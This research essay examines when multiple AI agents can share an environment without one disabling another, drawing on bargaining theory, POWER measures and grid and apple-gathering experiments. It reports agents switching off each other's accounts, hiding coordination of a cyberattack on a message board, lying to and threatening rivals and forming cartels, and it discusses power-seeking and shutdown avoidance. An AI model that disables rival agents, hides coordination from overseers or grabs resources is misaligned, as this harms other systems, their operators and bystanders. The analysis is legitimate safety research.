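# How several AI agents can share an environment without one disabling the others

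## What coexistence means, and how it differs from cooperation and bargaining

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that writes software, buys goods or runs a warehouse without a person approving each step. Companies now run many agents at once, often on the same machines, in the same code or in the same markets. These agents can help or hinder each other, and one may do better at its own task by locking the others out, taking the resources they run on, or deleting them. Coexistence means that all the agents keep the ability to act over time. Research on when it lasts draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, and more recently on experiments with agents built from large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

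*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that the AI company Anthropic ran on its own Claude models. In one, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second, each trying to get its own jobs in. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Nearly every request failed even though no agent had attacked another. In a different experiment, coding agents with conflicting instructions did attack, and switched off each other's user accounts. What must be true of the agents, and of the machines they share, for all of them to remain able to work?

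### Agency, disabling and stability

A shared environment is any setting in which one agent's actions change what the others can do. Game theorists often model it as a Markov game, in which every agent picks an action, and the current state and the actions together determine the probability of each next state and each agent's reward. In the job-queue experiment, the state would include how full the queue is, and one agent's burst of requests changes that for every agent.

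An agent's agency is its continuing ability to act and to reach a range of goals. An agent that gives up on a task has failed at it, but still has its agency if its account and its share of the machine are intact. Agency is harder to measure than to define, because how useful an agent's options are depends on what it might want. One candidate measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a given state over many possible goals.

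Disabling another agent means removing most or all of its agency, temporarily or permanently. Changing an agent's password disables it until someone restores the account, while wiping its only copy disables it permanently. For most purposes, though, a long enough lockout is as bad as deletion. Suppose we measure agency by future reward, with each step counting 99% as much as the step before, and a lockout freezes an agent and then leaves it where it was. A freeze of 10 steps leaves the agent with about 90% of its agency, measured from the start of the lockout, and a freeze of 500 steps leaves it with less than 1%.

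A working definition of coexistence needs a floor for each agent, a level of agency below which it can no longer do much. The agents coexist from some moment on if every agent's agency stays at or above its floor from then on. Their coexistence is stable if, in addition, no agent or group of agents would gain by pushing any agent below its floor, and small disturbances don't push any agent below it either. The mathematics doesn't determine where the floor should go. If it is near zero, an agent that has a login but nothing to run on still counts as coexisting, and if it is high, ordinary competition for a busy machine counts as a failure. Agents can lose resources and still coexist, as long as each stays above its floor.

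The part about gains resembles a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. But a Nash equilibrium isn't enough for coexistence. Two agents might still gain by jointly removing a third, since the definition considers only one agent changing strategy at a time. It also sets no floors. A world in which one agent has permanently disabled all the others is a Nash equilibrium, because the disabled agents have no moves left and the survivor has no reason to change.

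The condition about small disturbances is hard to meet if agents can be permanently disabled. Game theorists have a standard test called stochastic stability, which identifies the arrangements a system still spends its time in as agents' random mistakes become very rare. This test doesn't work if a mistake can permanently delete an agent, because given unlimited time, some mistake will do so, however rare mistakes are. "At all later times" is therefore an ideal. A usable definition would require a high probability of coexistence over a long but finite period, or some way of bringing disabled agents back.

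Coexistence has no agreed formal definition, and neighbouring terms vary in meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "multi-agent stability" to mean resilience against failures that arise from interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and spreading errors. This excludes failures that come from any individual agent, so one agent deliberately removing the rest seems to fall outside the term. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) defines a "coexistence objective" for people and AI systems as the sum of four weighted terms minus a fifth, in a model where conflict enters as a penalty. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term can offset a loss on another. A floor, or required minimum, doesn't allow this, which is the main reason to prefer one here. If the worry is that some agent ends up unable to do anything,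 gains elsewhere shouldn't make up for that.

### Joint gains, shares, and being able to act tomorrow

Two established fields study questions close to this one, but not quite the same. One is cooperative AI, whose founding agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), defines it as research to help individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. The paper lists four things agents need for this: understanding of each other, communication, commitments that hold, and institutions such as norms and legal systems. In one of its examples, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind. The driver would happily let those cars past if their drivers could credibly promise not to take the space, but they can't, so everybody waits.

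By this standard things go well when agents who could all do better actually do. Agents outside the group are another matter, and Dafoe and colleagues are open about it. Criminals with a good reputation system cooperate better too. Many of the relevant skills also serve coercion: to understand an agent is partly to know its weak points, and an agent that can make a binding promise can make a binding threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, names "disempowering other agents" as one of the harmful uses it has in mind when it decides which capabilities to support. (It also says that "cooperative intelligence" needs further research before anyone can fully define it.)

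Dafoe and colleagues still expect broad increases in cooperative skill to be good on balance. One of their reasons is that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay about equally matched relative to before. They concede that this argument works best for coercion that only redistributes wealth. They rely on deterrence to limit destructive coercion, and give nuclear weapons as the example. Disabling another agent is destructive, and the chess comparison doesn't apply to it because a disabled agent, unlike the loser of a chess game, can't play again.

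Bargaining is a different problem, in which the parties can gain from a deal but want different shares of the gains. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) treats it as a two-person game that is not zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The game is defined by the payoffs the two sides could reach by agreement and by the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. Nash showed that only one rule for choosing a deal meets four conditions: the deal should waste no available gains, treat the two sides alike if their positions are alike, not depend on the units in which either side measures its payoffs, and not change when options the parties wouldn't have chosen are removed. That rule, now called the Nash bargaining solution, picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative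 Games* (1953) extends the treatment to situations in which threats play a role.

An invented example shows how far these standards can come apart. Agents A and B share 12 units of computing time. A unit is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. To get the largest total value, A should have everything: 12 units at 3 each make 36, and every unit moved to B loses 2. (Cooperative AI researchers aren't committed to adding up values like this. "Joint welfare" can also mean that nobody ends up worse off than before, but then the answer depends on what each agent had to begin with, and that leads back to bargaining.)

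Now A and B bargain, and neither gets anything if talks fail. If A gets x units, A gains 3x and B gains 12 − x. The product 3x(12 − x) is largest at x = 6, so they split the time evenly. A's higher value per unit doesn't affect the split, because multiplying every product by 3 doesn't change which x gives the largest one.

Suppose next that A can disable B, but doing so reduces A's payoff by 3. If talks fail, A disables B, takes all 12 units and ends up with 36 − 3 = 33, while B gets nothing. The disagreement point therefore moves from (0, 0) to (33, 0). The product to maximise is now (3x − 33)(12 − x), which peaks at x = 11.5, leaving B with half a unit. More generally, if disabling B reduces A's payoff by c, where c is at most 36, B gets c/6 units. B's share depends on how much A would lose by disabling it, not on how much B needs in order to function.

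If B needs at least 1 unit to run at all, the outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Units to A | Units to B | Total value | Can B run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total value | 12 | 0 | 36 | No |
| Nash bargain, no threats | 6 | 6 | 24 | Yes |
| Nash bargain, A can disable B at a cost of 3 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 35 | No |
| Each takes 1 unit, 10 stand idle | 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

Agents can achieve joint gains or an efficient bargain without coexisting, and the last row shows that the reverse is also possible. Leaving ten units idle is a terrible outcome in terms of joint gains and bargaining efficiency, but both agents can still act.

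Repetition makes B's position worse if disabling is permanent. Suppose the 12 units become available again every day for ten days. If disabling wears off overnight, A has to spend 3 each day to keep B down, and B can bargain for half a unit a day. If disabling is permanent, A spends 3 only once, and Nash's rule gives B half a unit for the whole period, or a twentieth of a unit a day. A long future therefore makes removing B more attractive to A, whereas game theorists usually count on a long future to deter cheating, since an agent that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow.

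Even the 6–6 split doesn't stop A from spending its six units on disabling B. Nash's solution assumes that the parties keep their deal, but real agreements can fail because the sides hide information or can't commit to what they agreed. Researchers in cooperative AI can ask whether A and B achieved their joint gains, and bargaining theorists can ask how they divided those gains, but whether both agents can still act afterwards is a separate question.

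### Where disabling falls among multi-agent failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by whether the agents want the same things and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents whose objectives differ but overlap fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people would rather they compete, as in markets.

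Miscoordination can leave someone stuck even when no one bears any ill will. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. Drivers make way for an ambulance by pulling over to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian ones. When the two copies were put together in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

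Disabling another agent counts as conflict. One example of coercion and extortion that Hammond and colleagues mention is hacking another AI system to limit its resources or operational capacity. Their definition of conflict is broader and more technical than the everyday one. It covers any outcome, among agents with partly overlapping aims, in which at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse (an outcome off the Pareto frontier).

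Oddly, under this definition, whether disabling B counts as conflict in the 12-unit example depends on whether it lowers A's payoff. If it lowers A's payoff by 3, the payoffs are 33 and 0. The bargain of 11.5 and 0.5 units would have given them 34.5 and 0.5, which is better for both, so this is conflict. But if A loses nothing by disabling B, the payoffs are 36 and 0. B can't do better without A doing worse, so the definition doesn't count this as conflict. The same is true if B hands over all its computing time under threat.

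Hammond and colleagues study failures to cooperate, which all involve waste. They deliberately leave out settings where people would like agents to cooperate but one agent can only gain at another's expense, because they see no joint gains to miss there. That focus is reasonable, but it means their classification can't be used to determine whether every agent can still act. Disabling also doesn't fit within any one of their three categories. For example, two agents that team up to remove a third are cooperating with each other, and look more like colluders than parties to a conflict. Agents with identical goals can also kill each other's processes by accident.

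Coexistence within a group of agents can also harm those outside it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes several cases from the previous year, including one in which OpenAI agents got along with each other while using a hidden message board to coordinate a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, worries that fixing one kind of failure makes another worse. Agents trained to follow a group may join in its attacks, and agents trained to resist hostile agents may start conflicts. After Anthropic added training of the second kind, Claude lied to and threatened its rivals in a simulated business competition, and formed illegal cartels.

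### Does coexistence require cooperation?

Even if these standards are separate, agents might be able to meet one only by meeting another. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue for something close to this in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. By "solipsistic" AI they mean AI whose designers assume that the environment doesn't depend on what the agent does, that the world after release will resemble the training data, and that other agents can be treated as part of the environment and predicted. A superintelligence built this way would be extremely good at solving tasks that don't respond to it.

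An agent trained on past data learns regularities in how others behave and exploits them once released. The others notice and change what they do. The effect of a better strategy therefore has two parts, the direct gain and the loss from other agents' reactions. If the reactions are strong enough, the loss exceeds the gain, and the change that raises the agent's score in training lowers its performance in the world. Trivedi and colleagues call this the self-undermining property. They imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat.

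Trivedi and colleagues argue that building an agent to predict the reactions as well would not be enough. Other agents will adapt to the prediction too, in situations that have no precedent in any data. Even a perfect prediction would be insufficient in an open society, where people expect to be able to contest decisions that affect them. AI systems therefore have to take part in cooperation, which they define as the negotiation process by which a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. Competition can be part of that process. They claim that cooperation in this sense is "a necessary condition for sustained beneficial outcomes".

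The formal part of the argument has a gap that matters a good deal for coexistence. It depends on the other agents being able to react in ways that hurt the agent ignoring them. If that agent disables the others, it avoids this loss, and the environment becomes static again, as the solipsistic designer assumed. Ignoring other agents therefore backfires for as long as they can react, but an agent strong enough to remove them has no reason under this argument to refrain, and arguably has one more reason to do it. The point about open societies still holds, since people may refuse to tolerate such a system, but only while they have the power to refuse.

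Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competitive selection favours cooperation only when agents repeatedly meet the same identifiable partners and can build reputations and punish defectors, and when damage builds up slowly enough for selection to take effect. This is their reply to the more optimistic view that competition will produce cooperation by itself because users and regulators will drop systems that behave badly. AI agents often meet anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. The argument seems right, and permanent disabling makes the problem worse because it rules out any further interaction with the disabled agent.

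Agents that neither cooperate nor fight pose a different challenge. In another of Anthropic's experiments, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files and got in each other's way. In the runs with 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of those went into the game. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, though Anthropic notes that they did so "by hardly working together at all". The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely by itself. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared files and got most of their changes in.

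The agents that kept to themselves look like a counterexample. Anthropic doesn't describe any agent in those runs losing its ability to act, yet the agents cooperated very little in the ordinary sense. Trivedi and colleagues could answer that keeping to one's own files is a convention, and that settling on a convention is selecting an equilibrium. By their definition it probably is, but then nearly any peace counts as cooperation, and adding that peace requires cooperation tells us little. They could also answer that their claim is about "beneficial" outcomes, and the games were bad. But the games were bad with every model, including Sonnet 5, so it's hard to blame that on the agents keeping apart.

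Bare coexistence doesn't seem to need cooperation in the ordinary sense, at least where agents have room to keep apart. In the game experiment, each agent had its own machine. But in the job queue, one agent's requests crowded out another's, so leaving the others alone would have meant holding back, which is only worth doing if the others hold back too.

Keeping apart can also be unstable. In the 12-unit example, suppose A and B take 6 units each and never communicate. B is well above its floor. But A makes 18 this way and would make 33 by disabling B at a cost of 3, so A has a reason to do it. For A not to gain, disabling B would have to cost at least 18, or at least 180 if disabling is permanent and the two would otherwise carry on for ten days. That cost might come from retaliation by other agents, which takes some cooperation among them. It might equally come from strong access controls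 on B's account or an administrator who restores whatever A breaks. The calculation also changes if more than six units of computing time would do little for A's goal.

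## Two agents with unrelated goals on a small grid

A gains by disabling B in the 12-unit example because both can use the same computing time. Many AI researchers expect clashes like this even between agents with unrelated goals. Their reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An agent that books flights and an agent that proves theorems both need to stay switched on, and both can probably use more computing time, so they could become rivals.

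Most arguments for the thesis are informal. But on a small enough grid, a computer can calculate how useful each position is to each agent, and whether what helps one hurts the other. Harris and Suo (2022) did this in *Instrumental convergence* using POWER, a measure that Alexander Turner and colleagues had developed for single agents.

### What POWER measures

For an agent on its own, the formula is

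POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state of the environment, such as the agent's position on a grid. R(s) is the reward for being in that state, and the rewards for all states together represent a goal. V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, so an agent with γ = 0.1 is short-sighted and one with γ = 0.99 plans far ahead. E is an average over many possible goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

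Harris and Suo drew each reward uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Suppose a single agent on a 3x3 grid can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. If γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, and POWER is the expected value of the best reward within one step. From a corner, the agent can reach three cells (the corner itself and two neighbours), and the best of three rewards averages 3/4. It can reach four cells from an edge cell, where the average is 4/5, and five from the centre, where it is 5/6. If γ is close to 1, the agent can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there, so its POWER is about 9/10 wherever it starts.

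An agent permanently stuck in one state still has a POWER of 1/2, because it keeps collecting that state's reward. On this scale, the minimum POWER required for coexistence therefore has to be above 1/2.

### Eighty-one positions

With two agents, POWER has no obvious definition. How well one can do depends on what the other does, and if both play their best against each other there may be several Nash equilibria with different values. Harris and Suo got round this by making the agents learn one after the other. The first, H, stands for a human. The second, A, stands for a powerful AI that learns so much faster that the human seems to stand still. H learns the best policy for its goal while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's policy and train A to do as well as possible against it. Repeating this for many pairs of goals and averaging gives

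POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

and the same for A with its own rewards. V_H has no star because H is still following its old policy in a world where A now acts on purpose, and some other policy might serve H better.

Each agent can occupy any of the nine cells, and both can be on the same cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Harris and Suo compare two correlations, each running from −1 to 1. The goal correlation is between the two agents' rewards in a state, across the sampled pairs of goals. The POWER correlation is between the two agents' POWER, across the 81 states. A negative POWER correlation means that states that are useful to one agent, averaged over the goals it might have, tend to be bad for the other.

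If the two agents always have identical goals, the correlation between their POWER is exactly 1, because they receive the same reward at the same time. H's POWER is then slightly higher when H is in a corner and A, the more capable agent, has room to move in the centre (0.9206) than when their positions are reversed (0.9139).

That result makes POWER a problematic measure of coexistence. If H couldn't move, an A with the same goal would still collect good rewards for both, so H would have high POWER without any ability to act. Multi-agent POWER measures how well things go for an agent, including what others do for it. When the goals are unrelated, this problem mostly goes away, because A has no reason to help H.

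When the goals are unrelated, the correlation between H's and A's POWER is about −0.5. H's POWER is highest when H is in the centre and A is in a corner, and it falls as A gets more options. A's POWER depends on A's position and hardly at all on H's. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Another experiment mixed the two cases to find out how similar the goals must be for the misalignment to disappear. With some probability the agents drew the same goal, and otherwise they drew unrelated ones. The POWER correlation reached zero at a goal correlation of about 0.2. That figure depends strongly on the method of mixing. Here it means that the agents have the same goal in one draw out of five and unrelated goals in the other four, which is rather different from two agents that always agree a little. Correlation is also a crude measure of agreement, because two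 agents' rewards can correlate well overall even when the outcome A likes best is among the worst for H. A capable A would pursue that outcome.

The correlation of −0.5 comes from how the rewards are assigned, since the agents can walk through each other and the grid contains nothing to own or use up. Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for each joint state, so H faces a new set of rewards every time A moves. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, and the correlation across all 81 combinations would be exactly 0.

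The effect is easiest to see in agents that look one step ahead. If A has k possible moves, H, which learned while A moved at random, can judge each of its own moves only by an average of k random rewards. These averages cluster more tightly around 1/2 as k grows, so H gains less by choosing between them. From the centre, H can expect a reward of about 0.70 if A is in a corner with three moves, and 0.65 if A is in the centre with five. A knows H's frozen policy, so it can pick the best of its k rewards. Repeating the calculation for all 81 states gives a POWER correlation of about −0.6, so unpredictability by itself can produce a figure like the one Harris and Suo found.

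This makes the 3x3 result weaker evidence for the usual account of instrumental convergence, in which agents compete because they need the same resources. It does support a different reason for agents to interfere with each other. If A couldn't move, H's expected reward from the centre would rise from 0.65 to 5/6, so H would gain by immobilising A even though neither has anything the other wants. A would gain nothing by immobilising H, because it can already predict H perfectly. So, at least for agents that look one step ahead, the weaker agent has the motive to disable the stronger one but is less likely to be able to.

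### When one agent can stand in the other's way

Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells and, in half of the runs, stopped them from occupying the same cell. With that rule, an agent in a corridor blocks the other from passing. The goals were unrelated throughout.

| Agents | POWER correlation if they can overlap | POWER correlation if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
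| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduces the misalignment between short-sighted agents. When the agents are adjacent, each loses a possible move, so both have less POWER and both benefit from keeping their distance. Blocking lowered H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 in one position where the agents were side by side, but barely changed it in another where A was at a junction slightly further away.

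For far-sighted agents, the rule makes things worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right where A can trap H by blocking the way out. A's POWER is highest in exactly the states where H is in the corridor and A is close enough to shut it in, and H's POWER is particularly low there. The reason is probably the same as on the small grid: A's rewards also depend on where H is, and an H confined to a few cells can't move away from a combination of positions that gives A a high reward. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised γ above about 0.9, which surprised them.

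This blockade is the closest these experiments come to one agent disabling another. H can still move inside the corridor, and it's free again as soon as A leaves. A has to stand guard to maintain the blockade, which it wouldn't need to do if it could remove H permanently. Later experiments with scarce food let agents remove each other.

Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on a handful of examples. The post includes only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. Harris has released the code as POWERplay, so anyone can test other rewards and rules.

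### Why POWER is scarce between pure rivals

A theorem gives a more general reason to expect rivalry, though only where the players' interests are completely opposed. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, consider players who each draw a goal and then all act at once. Each player's reward depends on its own goal and on everyone's actions. Fix a strategy for every player, meaning a rule for how to act given its goal, possibly at random. Player i's POWER is then

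POWER(i) = E[max over a of f(t, a)]

where t is the player's goal, a is an action open to it, and f(t, a) is the reward it can expect from that action if the others keep to their strategies. The average E runs over the goals the player might have. Put simply, POWER is how well a player could do by choosing its best action while everyone else carries on as before.

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, whatever their goals and actions. In such a game, the theorem states, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and it adds up to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof takes four steps:

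1. Take one player with one particular goal. Its best action earns at least as much as its strategy does, because the strategy can only pick from the same actions.
2. Average over the goals the player might have. Its POWER is at least the reward it actually expects.
3. Add up over all players. Their total POWER is at least their total expected reward, which is c because the game is constant-sum.
4. The two totals are equal only if no player, with any goal it might have, could do better with another action. That is the definition of a Nash equilibrium for a game like this, and at any Nash equilibrium the totals are equal for the same reason.

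Total POWER therefore exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain by changing its strategy alone.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they don't, so c = 0. Each player has only one goal, so there is nothing to average over.

| First player | Second player | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Sum |
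|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Mixes evenly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixes evenly | Mixes evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always heads | Can only show heads | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the top row, the first player can't improve on an average of 0, because the second player's coin is random. The second player could win every time by showing tails, which gives it POWER even though it isn't doing so. When both play heads and tails with equal probability, neither can exploit the other, and the sum of their POWER drops to the constant.

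A player that improves its strategy doesn't raise its own POWER, which already assumes the best response. It only takes away the other player's chance to profit from its mistakes. In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the measure gives players more total power the worse they all play, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that better play does leave less to exploit, and that using shares would hide this. Turner seems right if the question is how exploitable everyone is. For coexistence, though, the first row should be a cause for concern, because the second player would lose its POWER of 1 as soon as its opponent learned to mix.

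The last row shows what happens if someone takes away one of the second player's two moves. The players are again at a Nash equilibrium and the sum is again 0, but the second player now loses every round. The theorem fixes the total at equilibrium but not how it is divided, so it may hold equally well whether both agents can act or only one can. It does imply that between two equilibria of the same constant-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Stavrianos and Turner use "power-scarcity" for the broader idea that gaining POWER tends to come at another player's expense. They only conjecture that this holds beyond constant-sum games.

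Few real situations are constant-sum. Dividing 12 units of computing time between agents that value it equally might be, but if A loses something by disabling B, the total falls when they fight. Games in which all players receive the same reward are at the other extreme. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that total POWER in these games equals the sum of what each player could have in its best case, but this can't be true of every set of strategies. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both choose tails, 1 if both choose heads and 0 if they differ. If both are choosing heads, neither can do better than 1 by switching alone, although each could have 2 in its best case. Agents with identical goals can therefore be stuck with low POWER because they failed to coordinate.

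Most shared environments lie between these extremes. In a follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, Stavrianos tried to measure how far the players' interests agree in an arbitrary game, hoping to predict how scarce POWER would be. The paper offers a candidate measure that behaves correctly at both extremes, but whether it predicts scarcity is still an open question.

### From rivalry to disabling

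Both works make it plausible that agents with unrelated goals will often prefer each other to be weak. Several more steps separate that preference from agents disabling each other, and the grid experiments skip some of those steps by design.

The model leaves out retaliation. H learned before A did and can't change its policy afterwards, so A never has to account for H's response. Trivedi and colleagues' argument that ignoring other agents backfires because they react therefore doesn't apply. Harris agreed in discussion that the set-up is useful for the limiting case of an AI that far outpaces people, and much less so for the period before that. It fits two copies of the same model on one server even less, since each can adapt to the other. The model also assumes that A knows H's policy perfectly, so it can't represent agents with identical goals that might arm themselves just in case because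 they know little about each other's intentions.

POWER is an average over goals, and no agent in the experiments maximises it. Each A has one particular goal and heads for whatever combination of positions rewards it most. Blocking H's corridor helps A with enough goals to raise the average, but it may not help with the particular goal A has.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines what can be predicted about an agent when nothing is known about its goal. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. If one option leaves open every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that option and will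 accept some risk to get it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a destroyed agent can affect nothing, and a surviving agent could in principle get the same result by doing nothing.

However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which one an agent with an unknown goal will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it pick a favourite, which gets a probability of 3/12, while the other nine get 1/12 each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates one should take the first option, which guarantees it an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. So neither option gives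 more power to both agents. POWER does rank every state on Harris and Suo's grids, but only because they assumed evenly spread, independent rewards. They note that real-world rewards tend to be sparser, with a few very large ones.

An agent can seek power without taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order a pizza, and all of them are so meek that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each can bring about any pizza, so each has absolute power. As in Stavrianos and Turner's definition, an agent's power depends on what the others would do. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, and leaves open the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

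*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is a more hostile critique. It criticizes the argument that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity, but much of the criticism also applies to the idea of agents disempowering each other. Thorstad separates two claims that people often confuse, that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals and that a wide range of agents would pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The POWER results are evidence only for the first claim.

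Thorstad also examines the theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which imply that most reward functions favour states with more options, and hence favour avoiding shutdown. These theorems concern keeping one's own options open. That agents will also gather resources at others' expense is, as Thorstad points out, an extrapolation that Turner and colleagues offer as a conjecture. Removing other agents can even close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to deal with. (Thorstad takes this point from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow.)

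The theorems compare states by the number and arrangement of further states the agent can reach from them. Thorstad shows how easy this is to manipulate by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. By the theorems' standard, most reward functions then favour going to Dreamland. If real agents would go there, the danger is easy to fix. If they would recognise it as a form of shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. The grids have the same weakness, because every extra cell counts as another chance of a high reward, even if it barely differs from the cell next to it.

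Thorstad's last objection is that the theorems concern how many rearrangements of an agent's goal would favour avoiding shutdown, while the agent acts on the goal it has. Training doesn't pick goals by shuffling rewards at random. Turner has since given a related warning about his own work in a note on his website's copy of the theorem post. He calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, because reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming what the agent pursues.

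Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that the Dreamland argument works by relabelling states so that one set counts as a copy of another, while Tarsney's two strongest results involve no relabelling. On the definitions of power used in those results, Dreamland confers no more power than ordinary shutdown, because it doesn't let an agent bring about anything in the outside world. But those definitions rank very few real choices. Defenders can also accept that training shapes goals and still doubt that it does so reliably. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

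The bank robbery comparison also seems weaker between AI agents than between an AI and humanity. Thorstad's scruples are about people, and an agent trained to respect people might have no similar scruples about another program's account. Anthropic's coding agents switched off each other's accounts, but they had conflicting instructions. Their behaviour is therefore evidence of what trained agents do when their tasks clash, but little evidence about agents whose goals are merely unrelated.

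Tarsney's analysis suggests also looking at how much an agent would gain by removing a rival. Convergence predicts behaviour best where agents have a good chance of near-absolute power, and worst in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and nobody can dominate. A grid with two agents is close to the first case, since whichever agent removes the other has the whole grid. With eighty agents, removing one leaves seventy-eight others that can still interfere and may have noticed the removal.

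## Agents that can remove each other when food runs short

The worst an agent could do to another on Harris and Suo's grids was to shut it in a corridor. Other researchers have built worlds in which agents collect food and can remove each other, which leaves more food for those that remain. These worlds test whether agents disable each other because there isn't enough food for all of them. If shortage were the only cause, supplying more food would be enough to stop them.

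### Two agents and a patch of apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Gathering game. Two agents move around a small grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and a rival that the beam hits twice drops out of the game for a set time. Hits bring neither agent a reward or penalty, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the rival is gone.

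Each agent learned by trial and error with its own small neural network, and treated the other agent as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired, counting only the time when both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or tagged agents stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training. Where further training changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it.

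The paper calls the length of the time-out the "cost of conflict", but a longer time-out harms the tagged agent and benefits the attacker. In the case of A and B and their 12 units of computing time, A likewise had more reason to disable B if the effect lasted.

A rough calculation shows how the two settings interact. Suppose f apples grow back per step, two agents share them equally, and one agent alone can pick at most c per step. Tagging a rival takes k steps, during which the attacker picks nothing, and then removes the rival for N steps.

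- If f is at least 2c, the rival only takes apples that the attacker couldn't have picked anyway, so tagging gains nothing.
- If f is c or less, the attacker gets f per step instead of f/2 while the rival is out. It gains N × f/2 and loses k × f/2, so tagging pays whenever N is greater than k.
- In between, tagging pays only if the time-out is long enough. At f = 1.5c, an agent gets 0.75c per step when sharing and c when alone, so N has to be more than three times k.

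Once food is below c, making it scarcer doesn't strengthen the case for attacking, because the gain and the loss shrink by the same proportion. The case depends on whether one agent could use up all the food by itself. An AI agent might be able to do this with computing time, because a program that can run in many copies may have no practical limit on how much it can use.

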